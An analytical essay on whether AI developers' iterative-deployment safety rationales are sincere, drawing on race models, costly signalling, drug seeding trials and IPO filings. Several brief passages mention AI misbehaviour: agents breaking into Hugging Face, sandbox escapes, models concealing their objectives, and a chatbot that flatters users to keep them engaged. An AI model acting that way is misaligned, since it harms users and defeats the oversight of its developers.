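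It also lets each team choose only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race if that risk is low and slow down voluntarily if it is high. In between, either outcome is possible.

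Here secrecy makes things worse, because a firm that can hide its progress until it deploys can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking away more tempting. Armstrong and colleagues found the reverse, and the difference seems to come from the chance to respond. Releasing models fairly often could therefore help rivals keep each other in check, a benefit of iterative deployment that is separate from learning from users. Mutual restraint also depends on the disaster hurting the firms themselves. They have much less reason to slow down when a harm falls mainly on outsiders, as many AI harms do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, gives the example of people whose faces appear in fake intimate images. It also warns that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

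In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, combines both reasons for haste in a model of three laboratories that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. In the model, the laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that outperforms the best human scientists. A common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%.

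The 18 months and the 75% starting risk are inputs that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and he calls the exercise illustrative. His breakdown of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule is more informative. The contest for the prize accounts for about 65% of the gap, or 44% if the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%. The rest comes from each laboratory ignoring the danger it creates for the others.

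Gan also finds that one laboratory slowing down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone, because its rivals slow down only partly. He applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, so in his model the race continues at the same speed.

### A three-month delay

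An example with invented numbers shows how the best release date for a firm can differ from the best date for society. A developer can release a model now, with an expected harm of 100, or test it for three more months and cut the expected harm to 40. If it waits, people miss out on benefits worth 30 and the firm loses 20 in revenue. The firm bears a tenth of any harm, through lawsuits, repairs and damage to its reputation.

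| | Waiting cuts harm from 100 to 40 | Waiting teaches nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that society avoids by waiting | 60 | 0 |
| Benefits that society loses | 30 | 30 |
| **Society's net result from waiting** | **+30** | **−30** |
| Harm that the firm avoids by waiting | 6 | 0 |
| Revenue that the firm loses | 20 | 20 |
| **Firm's net result from waiting** | **−14** | **−20** |

In the first case, society would be better off if the firm waited, but the firm prefers to release now. In the second, waiting would only delay the same harm by three months and deprive people of the benefits in the meantime, so releasing now is better for both society and the firm. The firm releases on the same date in both cases, so an outsider who sees only the release can't tell which case it was.

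Learning from users changes society's payoff from early release more than the firm's. Suppose that, in the first case, an early release also yields lessons that make the next model safer. If those lessons are worth more than 30, society is better off if the firm releases now, which fits OpenAI's argument. The firm gets only a tenth of the lessons' value, and it would have released early without them.

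The firm's choice would be closer to society's if it bore more of the harm. Once its share passes a third, waiting saves it more than the 20 it loses in revenue. Gans finds in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* that liability after the fact works better than restrictions beforehand in many scenarios, although a firm can't pay for harm that exceeds its assets.

A rule could also reduce what the firm loses by waiting. If 15 of the 20 would go to rivals that released in the meantime, holding every firm back for three months would cut the loss to 5. The firm would then gain slightly from waiting, even if it bore only a tenth of the harm.

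Early release can therefore be the right policy, particularly when harm appears only once people use the system and the developer can undo the release. But a private firm would often keep the same schedule even when it was the wrong policy. Its release dates are weak evidence of its reasons unless it sometimes accepts a loss for the sake of safety, which economists would call a costly signal.

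## How to tell a sincere safety strategy from a convenient one

A company has a sincere safety strategy if safety findings change what it releases and when, even when this hurts its business. A convenient strategy follows commercial interest, and the company explains it in terms of safety. Release dates alone are weak evidence of a developer's reasons, so an outsider trying to tell the two apart needs to look for events that would happen much more often under one strategy than the other.

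### Why most releases prove little

A likelihood ratio measures how well an event separates two hypotheses. It is the probability of the event if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose someone initially thinks a developer's safety strategy is equally likely to be sincere or convenient, then sees one of the three events below. The percentages are made up for illustration and are not estimates about any real company.

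| Event | Probability if sincere | Probability if convenient | Likelihood ratio | Chance of sincerity, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company releases a model with a system card | 95% | 95% | 1 | 50% |
| The company shelves a finished flagship model | 30% | 5% | 6 | 86% |
| The company hurries its tests after a written warning | 10% | 40% | 1/4 | 20% |

Publishing system cards, even at each of ten launches, doesn't help show whether a company's safety strategy is sincere. Customers, journalists and regulators expect them from every large developer, so a company that uses iterative deployment only to justify commercial releases will publish them too.

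If a company shelves a finished flagship model, the odds that it is sincere rise to six to one, a probability of 86%. Only 30% of sincere companies in this example would shelve the model, but doing so is still strong evidence because convenient companies would do it far less often.

If one company did both of the last two things, the ratios would multiply to 1.5 and the chance of sincerity would be 60%. This assumes that, for a given kind of company, neither event makes the other more likely. That could easily be false. For example, a company might shelve one model because hurried tests on the previous one had embarrassed it.

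The 5% is the least certain number, because a convenient company that faces lawsuits or an official investigation has business reasons to shelve a risky model. If that raises the 5% to 15%, the chance that a company that shelves a model is sincere falls from 86% to 67%. Drawing a conclusion from a real case, such as OpenAI's reported shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, requires estimating this number first.

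Releasing a model can also be evidence of whether a company is sincere, if the company had a reason not to release it. Suppose that 70% of sincere companies and 95% of convenient ones would not shelve a finished flagship after finding a serious problem in it. One such decision then lowers the probability that a developer is sincere from 50% to 42%, and five lower it to 18%. A long record without a shelved product therefore counts against a developer, but only the occasions when it had found a serious problem should be included.

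### Costly signals

Shelving a flagship model is a costly signal of concern for safety only if a company without that concern would find it too expensive. If such a company could also afford it, or would recover the money through publicity, shelving the model doesn't help distinguish sincere companies from insincere ones.

The political scientist Kai Quek (2020), writing about threats between states in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, sorts costly signals by when the sender bears the cost and whether the cost depends on the sender keeping its word. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) applied Quek's four mechanisms to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

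| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Effect of keeping its word | AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Before or while signalling | None | Large investments in facilities for testing AI |
| Tied hands | Later | The sender pays only if it backs down | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Installment costs | Later, once or over time | None | Continued verification of AI systems |
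| Reducible costs | Before or while signalling | The sender recovers some of the cost | Investment in AI models that people can interpret more easily |

CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions that will harm the sender if it backs down. This definition best fits tied-hands signals, because a sender bears sunk costs whatever it does next.

The mechanisms available to a developer deciding on a release differ a good deal in how much they reveal about its sincerity. A testing laboratory costs about the same for a company that is sincere about safety as for one that isn't, and both can advertise it. A promise to withhold any model that fails a test constrains a company only if customers, staff or courts would punish it for breaking the promise. A delay costs the company more the longer it lasts.

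Reducible costs are the least obvious. Quek's everyday example is someone who threatens to move out after a quarrel and has already packed. Packing makes the threat more believable because it makes leaving easier. Similarly, a developer that has already paid for tools to examine and repair a model has made it cheaper to act on what they find, which is some evidence that it means to do so.

Quek tested all four mechanisms in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults. Each read about a country that threatened to go to war over territory, learned what the threat had cost or would cost that country on a scale from 0 (costless) to 10 (extremely costly), and rated how likely the country was to carry it out. For sunk costs, tied hands and installment costs, a threat with a cost of 10 was much more credible than a costless one, but a threat with a cost of 2 was not. Reducible costs made threats more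 credible even at 2.

This supports the suspicion that small sacrifices for safety are weak evidence of sincerity. But the evidence is a limited guide to AI companies, because the participants knew the cost as a number, while outsiders have to guess what a delay costs a developer. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* also warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments.

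Also, the experiment measured what people find believable, not who is bluffing. In an earlier experiment by Quek, players with strong resolve were more likely to pay for a signal, but their opponents were just as likely to give way without one. An honest signal can therefore fail to influence the people it is meant to convince.

### What CSET made of OpenAI and Anthropic

In a CSET report, Imbrie and colleagues compared two decisions by leading developers. OpenAI published a system card alongside GPT-4, and Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. Both decisions went beyond statements, but Imbrie and colleagues treat Anthropic's delay as the more successful signal. Anthropic accepted the possible loss of future revenue, which counts as an installment cost, and avoided adding to the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's launch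 seemed to have spurred.

Helen Toner, one of the report's three authors, worked on it in her role at CSET while she sat on OpenAI's board. She left the board in November 2023, soon after the report appeared. As a board member, she had no obvious reason to rank a competitor above OpenAI, so the comparison deserves some weight, although it is still three people's judgment of two events.

The comparison is consistent with the likelihood ratios, since almost any developer might publish a card, but fewer would give up a head start. It is hard to say how many fewer. Claude was not yet on sale, so nobody outside Anthropic could know how much the delay cost, and a company can learn from watching a competitor go first.

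Installment costs also have the weakness, as Quek points out, that the sender may stop incurring them. A critic summarised in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. The company later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as being at the frontier. If the critic is right about that impression, the delay of the first Claude was evidence of Anthropic's intentions at the time but only weak evidence of its later ones.

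Quek proposes supporting installment costs with tied hands, such as a written commitment that would be embarrassing to abandon. That works only if the embarrassment is large enough. Anthropic has since amended its central safety pledge. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that the company is dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. If the main consequence of revising a pledge is criticism from people who already doubted the developer, the pledge was a weak constraint.

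### The medical precedent: seeding trials

In a seeding trial, a drug company recruits doctors to try a new drug on their patients and record the results, but its main aim is to get those doctors into the habit of prescribing it. Iterative deployment is similar in that the seller also gets many people to use a product and says it wants to learn. In two drug trials, lawsuits uncovered internal documents that showed what the companies intended.

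In 1999 Merck began a trial called ADVANTAGE to see whether its new painkiller Vioxx or an older one, naproxen, was easier on patients' digestive systems. According to NEJM Clinician, 600 investigators began enrolling patients about two months before American regulators approved Vioxx. They randomly assigned 2,785 people with osteoarthritis to Vioxx and 2,772 to naproxen. The *Annals of Internal Medicine* published the results in 2003, and its editors did not know that anything was wrong.

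Hill, Ross and colleagues (2008), in *The ADVANTAGE seeding trial*, concluded from Merck's internal documents that its marketing division designed the trial and collected, analysed and distributed the data. Merck hid the marketing purpose from patients, doctors and research ethics boards.

*Bad seed* (2008), an article for members of such boards, describes how the researchers found this out. They searched a database of about a million documents from the lawsuits over Vioxx's effects on the heart, read about 2,000 and kept about 100. One, a form nominating Merck's marketing staff for an award, listed getting doctors to try the drug as an objective of the study, to "accelerate uptake of Vioxx". In another, a marketing employee wrote, "It may be a seeding study, but let's not call it that".

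Hill's team had worked as paid consultants for the people suing Merck, which is a reason for some caution. However, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Merck faces another round of criticism* (2008) reports that a charitable foundation funded the research itself. Jonathan Edelman, one of Merck's scientific directors, defended Merck's study. He said that when the company conceived it in 1998, nobody had settled whether Vioxx was easier on the stomach. He also said that the medical and scientific affairs department designed the study and the heads of clinical research and biostatistics approved it. He attributed the "seeding study" memo to a public affairs employee who had misunderstood the term.

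Hill agreed that the science in ADVANTAGE was sound. But he argued that doctors had no real uncertainty for it to resolve, because Merck had already run trials on the same question and was preparing a better one.

The other trial, STEPS, was much cruder. In the 1990s Parke-Davis, now part of Pfizer, recruited 772 doctors to give its epilepsy drug Neurontin to patients whose seizures other drugs had not fully controlled. The Hospitalist's *Subverting the Scientific Process* reports what Samuel Krumholz, David Egilman and Joseph Ross found when they examined the company's documents in 2011. Parke-Davis deliberately chose doctors with little or no research experience and limited each to about four patients. Everyone knew which drug the patients were taking, and the trial had no control group. The strict dosing schedule led to the exclusion of 87% of the subjects. Sales representatives sat in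 on appointments, recorded the data and discouraged the use of competing drugs.

Parke-Davis did use a control group to measure the effect of its marketing. It compared the prescriptions of participating doctors with those of neurologists who had not taken part, and found that only the participants prescribed more Neurontin, with a 38% rise after an introductory briefing. Krumholz, Egilman and Ross had consulted for plaintiffs, two of them for pay, in lawsuits against Pfizer over the drug. In reply to their findings, Pfizer defended the drug's safety and effectiveness but did not address the trial's purpose.

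### What the trials suggest about AI releases

A feature can look suspicious without distinguishing sincere strategies from convenient ones. Hill's team found it suspicious that Merck had aimed for only six patients per doctor. The final figure was about nine. In *Marketing trials, marketing tricks*, Matheson (2017) studied 68 trials funded solely by manufacturers and published in leading medical journals, and the median was also nine patients per centre. He concludes that seeding, or running trials mainly for marketing, is widespread in industry research. It is equally fair to conclude that a low number can't identify seeding trials, because so many trials have one. Releasing a chatbot to millions of people is a similar clue. It looks like marketing, but a company that needed to observe rare harms might also want many users.

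Asking sponsors about their intent doesn't help much either. In *Seeding Trials*, an editorial that accompanied Hill's findings, Sox and Rennie (2008) expected that a sponsor would claim a scientific purpose, which would be hard to disprove. They suggested asking whether the trial addresses an important question that earlier research hasn't answered. They also listed warning signs, such as the lack of a control group or an enrolment far larger than the question warrants. No single sign is conclusive, but several together should prompt ethics boards to ask more questions.

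*Seeding Trials* also asks why a company would recruit hundreds of doctors when a few large medical centres could answer the same question more efficiently. The equivalent question for AI is what a developer expects to learn from a public release that it couldn't learn from a few thousand monitored users. A developer would need a public release to learn about effects on schools, but not to learn about sandbox escapes, which OpenAI found with only its own staff.

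What a company measures is also a good clue, because measurement costs money and people spend it on what they want to know. Parke-Davis measured sales more rigorously than seizures. A developer does much the same if it compares two versions of a chatbot to see which keeps users longer but never compares them for harm.

The analogy fails because ChatGPT's users are not deceived in the same way. As the physician Caleb Alexander wrote in a commentary quoted in Psychiatric News' *When Drug Marketing Masqueraded as Scientific Study*, a seeding trial can succeed only by deceiving people, since few would knowingly join a study with little scientific value. ChatGPT is openly a product, and its users don't sign up to advance research. Merck's award form revealed a hidden purpose, but evidence that OpenAI wanted to sell something would not, because the dispute is about how much safety affects the decision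 to release.

Matheson found that readers of a published trial usually can't tell how much marketing shaped it, and that sometimes even experts can't without the company's own data. *Clinical drug trials in general practice* suggests that without internal documents, one has to judge from several features together. Its example is a trial of the heartburn drug esomeprazole, in which about 400 family doctors each enrolled a handful of patients.

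### Six tests

The tests below apply these lessons to release decisions. Each is based on a sacrifice that a company would refuse to make if iterative deployment were only a convenient rationale.

| Test | What a sincere strategy predicts | What a convenient strategy predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping rules | The company writes down beforehand what would stop a release, and keeps to it when that becomes expensive | The rules are vague, or the company loosens them as a model approaches the limit |
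| Testing time | Testing takes longer for bigger jumps in ability and after worrying results | Testing fits the launch date and gets shorter when rivals are about to release |
| Costly withholding | The company sometimes holds back a finished product that customers want | The company holds back only models that would earn little or bring lawsuits |
| Response to feedback | Warnings change the product or the date, even if the fix reduces use | The company fixes what embarrasses it and leaves profitable problems alone |
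| Spending on learning | The company measures harm as carefully as growth, and releases no more widely than its questions require | The company measures growth carefully and harm loosely |
| Outside access | Independent testers get enough time before release and may publish bad results | The company publishes its own results, and outsiders come in late or on its terms |

A stopping rule is weak evidence of a company's sincerity until a model reaches it, because any company can write a rule it never expects to meet. A sincere company may also have good reasons to revise a badly written rule, so the timing of a revision is more telling than the revision itself. A company that loosens a limit long before any model comes near it gives up nothing by doing so, whereas one that loosens it in the week before a launch has an obvious reason, which is to let the launch go ahead.

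Testing times are comparable only between similar releases tested with similar tools. A small update should take less testing than a new generation of models, and better tools can do in days what used to take months. A shortened test counts more against a developer's sincerity if its own testers objected than if they finished early.

When a company withholds a model, it is hard to work out what the company gave up. *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland, describes how in April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. Anthropic gave access to selected technology partners so that defenders could prepare before others had similar hacking abilities. Restricting access costs less than shelving a model altogether, and the publicity may repay some of the cost. It still costs more than an ordinary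 launch, so it should count as some evidence of sincerity.

A company's response to feedback is most revealing when fixing the problem would reduce use of its product. Sincere and insincere companies will both fix a fault that makes headlines, but only a sincere one has much reason to fix a model behavior that harms some users and keeps many others coming back.

A safety budget is hard to interpret as evidence of sincerity, because the same research can protect the public and make a product more reliable for paying customers. Work on harms that no customer would pay to remove is better evidence, as is a release no larger than the developer needs to answer its stated question.

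Outside access matters partly because the other tests depend on it. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders can't reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results, some of which rely on Anthropic's internal testing systems or on versions of the model that the public can't use. It adds that this is common in the industry and that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google on some points. Such a common practice hardly separates sincere strategies from convenient ones, but a developer that let outsiders repeat its tests would stand out.

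These tests can also become less informative over time. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) treats calls for transparency from governments and campaigners as signals that influence how companies behave. Once customers demand an audit or a law requires it, companies whose safety strategies are merely convenient will commission one too, and the likelihood ratio falls towards 1. The audits may make the public safer, but they reveal less about each company's intentions.

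### Patterns, not motives

All six tests rely on a pattern of decisions, so they can't distinguish pretext from rationalisation. A leader who lies about safety and one who has talked himself into believing the safety argument would release the same models on the same dates. For most purposes this matters little. Sox and Rennie suggest that a trial with an important question may be worth running whatever its sponsor wants from it, and a release may likewise be worth making whatever the developer's motive.

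A company doesn't have a single motive. At Merck, the head of research complained by email that small marketing studies were "intellectually redundant" and dangerous, while two top executives nominated the ADVANTAGE trial for a marketing award. Edelman said the email was about the heart results. Something similar can happen at an AI developer such as OpenAI, where some employees write warnings and others set launch dates.

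Matheson therefore prefers to speak of a spectrum of commercial influence, in which sound science and marketing coexist in the same trial. The likelihood ratios can allow for this with a third hypothesis, a mixed company that puts safety first for some risks and revenue first for others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a mixed company has a 25% chance of shelving a flagship and a 35% chance of hurrying tests after a warning. If all three kinds of company are equally likely at the start and an outsider sees both events, the chances are about 22% that the company is sincere, 15% that it is convenient and 64% that it is mixed.

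With only two hypotheses, the same events gave a 60% probability of sincerity. Much of that confidence came from leaving out the most likely explanation, that the company has mixed motives. Such a company might well shelve a model that can break into banks and, in the same month, release a chatbot that flatters lonely people because flattery makes them use it more.

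## What public release earns the developers

A developer earns money from a model only by giving customers access to it. Anthropic's revenue has grown roughly tenfold a year since 2023.

### Revenue, users and valuations

Companies usually quote a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, put OpenAI's run rate at $2 billion for 2023, $6 billion for 2024 and more than $20 billion for 2025. Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, have put the company's run rate at the end of those years at about $100 million, $1 billion and $9 billion.

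Anthropic has also had to publish the revenue it booked, because in October 2026 it filed a prospectus, the document a company must issue before selling shares to the public. The figures below come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) and, for 2026, from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

| Period | OpenAI run rate at the end | Anthropic run rate at the end | Revenue Anthropic booked |
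|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $2 billion | about $0.1 billion | $41 million |
| 2024 | $6 billion | about $1 billion | $386 million |
| 2025 | over $20 billion | about $9 billion | $4.59 billion |
| January to September 2026 | near $70 billion (unnamed sources) | about $68 billion (third-quarter revenue times four) | $33.2 billion |

The run rates are much higher than the booked revenue because a company growing this fast earns most of its money late in the year, but they are still the more flattering number.

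OpenAI's latest revenue figure is the least certain in the table. It comes from unnamed sources in Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), and a press report seven weeks earlier had put the figure at just over $40 billion. The two reports may not have measured the same thing. Unnamed sources can be right, though. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) notes that Anthropic's filing confirmed several things Reuters had reported about its finances.

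Sam Altman announced at OpenAI conferences that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025. Greg Brockman told a Wall Street Journal technology conference that most of OpenAI's revenue now comes from businesses, according to Sostav's *OpenAI будет готова к выходу на IPO в 2027 году*.

Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion when it filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO) in June 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Bloomberg reported in September that OpenAI was seeking new money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, though the company did not announce that figure itself. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November by selling shares at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion including employees' share options. The shares opened the next day at $111.50, which made the company worth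 around $2 trillion.

### Data, lock-in and advertising

Release also gives developers data. OpenAI trains its models on ChatGPT conversations unless users opt out, and Anthropic adopted a similar policy for individual users in 2025. Both exclude business customers' data by default. Developers can learn from these conversations both how people misuse a model and what they like about it, so collecting them is equally consistent with a sincere safety strategy and a commercial one.

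Individual users also bring in business customers. In its prospectus, quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026), Anthropic calls these users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine" because people who like Claude at home recommend it at work. "They seed adoption", the company adds. The phrase recalls the seeding trials, in which Merck wanted doctors to get used to prescribing Vioxx, though Merck hid that aim from the doctors and Anthropic published its own in the prospectus.

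Businesses that adopt a model early may find it hard to switch to another. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), a note for investors, estimates that a lead on benchmarks lasts about six to 12 months, but that switching costs last much longer. Its example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which customers have built into the automated systems that test and ship their software. If that is right, releasing first is valuable even when a rival soon has a better model.

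Many of Anthropic's customers, however, have no long-term contract and could cancel at any time (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*). None of the paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has led the market for long, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

Yeni Şafak also reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter. The company would not necessarily have lost that revenue without them, since many customers would have kept using older models. But customers who move to the newest model that quickly may also move to a rival's. A developer therefore has as much reason to release often when lock-in is weak as it has to release first when lock-in is strong.

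In February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. Subscribers pay the same each month however much they use the product, but advertisers pay for attention, so advertising makes heavier use more profitable. The researcher Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI that month over the decision. According to The New Republic, she argued that the company risked copying social media firms, which design their products to hold people's attention. OpenAI had promised beforehand that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers, and had said that it did not optimise for time spent in the product.

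Even if OpenAI keeps both promises, advertising gives it a new reason to hesitate over a fix that makes ChatGPT less absorbing. Anthropic has a similar incentive without advertisements, because most of what its customers pay depends on how much they use its models. Unlike people using a free chatbot, though, businesses that pay by use have a reason to watch their bills.

### What Anthropic told investors

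OpenAI's draft prospectus is still confidential. According to Yeni Şafak, Altman has called a listing in 2026 "ill-advised", and Brockman expects the company to be ready in 2027. Anthropic's prospectus is therefore the best public record of what a leading developer tells investors about safety and the pace of release. About 94 of its 335 pages cover risks.

Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that they could lose money because some of a model's abilities may come to light only after release, and the company might then have to withdraw, retrain or modify the model "at significant expense". OpenAI uses the same premise about abilities discovered late to argue for iterative deployment.

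Anthropic also warns that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and cannot guarantee that it will get them right. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic's models do a growing share of its research, which could make new models arrive too fast for the company to evaluate and safeguard them. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes a warning that the company may become less able to measure whether its models behave as intended, because models have become better at concealing their objectives.

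These last two admissions are a problem for iterative deployment, because a developer can apply the lessons of one model to the next only if it has time to learn them and can still trust its measurements.

Companies that go public routinely list every risk they can think of, partly because shareholders can sue over omitted risks. A developer with no concern for safety would publish much the same warnings, so they are weak evidence that a developer sincerely cares about safety. They are better evidence of the company's actual weaknesses, which it has little reason to exaggerate to potential investors.

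Anthropic's promises are more revealing than its warnings. The company disclosed in its IPO filing that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express's *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). But after a close reading of the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the company would not slow down on its own. Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and made the rest of Amodei's proposals for pacing AI development depend on the whole industry. Mowshowitz thinks that, to sound like a normal company, Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

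On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei took a firmer line. He wrote that the company would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary", and would not yield to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. In Quek's terms this is a tied-hands signal, which carries no penalty until the company breaks its word.

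Anthropic's structure makes the promise easier to keep. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests with those of the people its conduct affects and with a stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board, and the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. Public shareholders therefore can't force Anthropic to release a model.

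Anthropic's staff own shares in the company. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading, but most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest. At least until then, many of the people who build and test the models have a personal financial interest in how investors react to the next release.

### Does revenue pay for safety?

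Developers reply that commercial success pays for safety research. OpenAI gave this reason when it launched its first API in 2020. The claim is hard to check because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes a safety budget that outsiders could compare with its revenue. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, but that sum covers training models and serving customers as well as any safety experiments. Brockman gave no figure for the share of Astra's computing that goes into safety.

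In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. That month, Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (2024) cited unnamed sources who said that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for chips.

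Jan Leike, who had co-led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he resigned that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Altman agreed publicly that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. He did not dispute the shortage or mention the 20%.

The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered only the computing power secured by mid-2023. By Friar's figures, OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025. If "secured" meant capacity in use, a fifth of the 2023 total would have been only about 2% of what OpenAI had two years later. Keeping the promise would have taken a smaller share of capacity each year, so a chip shortage is a weaker excuse for the failure that Fortune's sources described.

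The episode is poor evidence about OpenAI's total spending on safety, because other teams also do safety work and the company may have spent more on it elsewhere. It is much better evidence that money from products doesn't automatically reach safety research, because OpenAI's revenue was growing quickly in the months when the team was reportedly short of resources.

Anthropic's accounts raise a different problem for the reply. By the end of June 2026 the company had raised $141.1 billion from investors and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could have paid for years of safety research without releasing another model. Anthropic could fairly answer that investors supplied the money because its products were selling, but that would not explain the timing of any one release.

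### What a delay would cost

The accounts also allow a rough estimate of what Anthropic would lose by waiting. Its revenue rose by about $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026, to $16.96 billion. If new models had produced the whole increase and a three-month delay had eliminated it, the loss would have equaled about 4% of the company's cash, which Anthropic can afford.

Anthropic's spending commitments make a longer delay in releasing a model riskier for the company. It has agreed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and $69.8 billion of that falls due within 12 months. Four quarters like the third would bring in about $68 billion, which is less than the amount due even before the company pays its staff. It therefore needs its revenue to keep growing, and new models are its main way to achieve that.

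A change in investors' expectations can move a developer's value by far more than a quarter's sales. In October some investors cut their estimates of Anthropic's value from roughly $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion within a week, after the company disclosed financial details at a private event. The fall was nearly a hundred times the $5.4 billion. A worldwide sell-off of technology shares probably contributed, and the valuation returned to $2 trillion on the first day of trading. But the swing suggests that a developer announcing a delay would worry more about its valuation than about the lost sales.

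All of this proves only that developers have a very strong interest in releasing models. A company that sincerely believes release improves safety would earn the same billions from a popular product as one that uses safety as a convenient rationale, so high revenue is almost no evidence for either motive. But it does make restraint harder, because a company that holds back a flagship model today puts billions at risk.

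The financial interest in release also doesn't lead every company to the same decision. In early September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public. In the same week, Anthropic told customers that a new release would interrupt medical and biology questions for safety reasons 85% less often, while OpenAI limited access to Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic may simply have removed false alarms, and OpenAI had business reasons for caution weeks after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but the two companies still acted differently with much the same financial motive.

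## The reasons and stopping rules that companies put in writing

Developers all have much the same financial reason to release models, so money can't explain why their policies differ or change. Their published documents are more useful because they show which reasons a company gave in which year, and whether it wrote down in advance what would make it stop.

### OpenAI's reasons from 2019 to 2026

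When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it withheld the full model because it worried that people would use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. In the announcement, *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, OpenAI called the decision an "experiment in responsible disclosure" and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, but said a delay would give people time to discuss the implications. OpenAI released the full model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse.

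When OpenAI launched its first API in June 2020, it gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the weights. The first was that revenue would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The second was that smaller companies would struggle to run such large models themselves, and the third was that OpenAI could respond to misuse more easily if it controlled access.

OpenAI's 2022 post on misuse emphasized learning from deployment, because GPT-3's users had surprised the company. Altman turned this into a general policy in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). He argued that a gradual transition to AGI would be better than a sudden one, and that deploying successively more powerful systems was the best way to manage it. If the harms of deployment began to outweigh its benefits, for example by helping malicious people or speeding up an unsafe race, OpenAI would significantly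 change its plans. But he didn't explain how anyone would measure this or who would decide. ChatGPT was three months old by then, and the CSET researchers later linked its launch to hurried work across the industry, so the condition about an unsafe race may already have been partly met.

In March 2025 OpenAI gave three purposes for iterative deployment: understanding safety and misuse, giving society time to adapt, and putting the benefits of AI into people's hands. It did not include revenue, the first reason on its 2020 list.

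OpenAI dropped the commercial reason while its income was growing from almost nothing to billions, which is what rationalisation would look like. The change could also be innocent, because a company has to explain why it is charging money when it launches a product, but not when it describes its safety principles. The change is therefore only weak evidence about OpenAI's motives.

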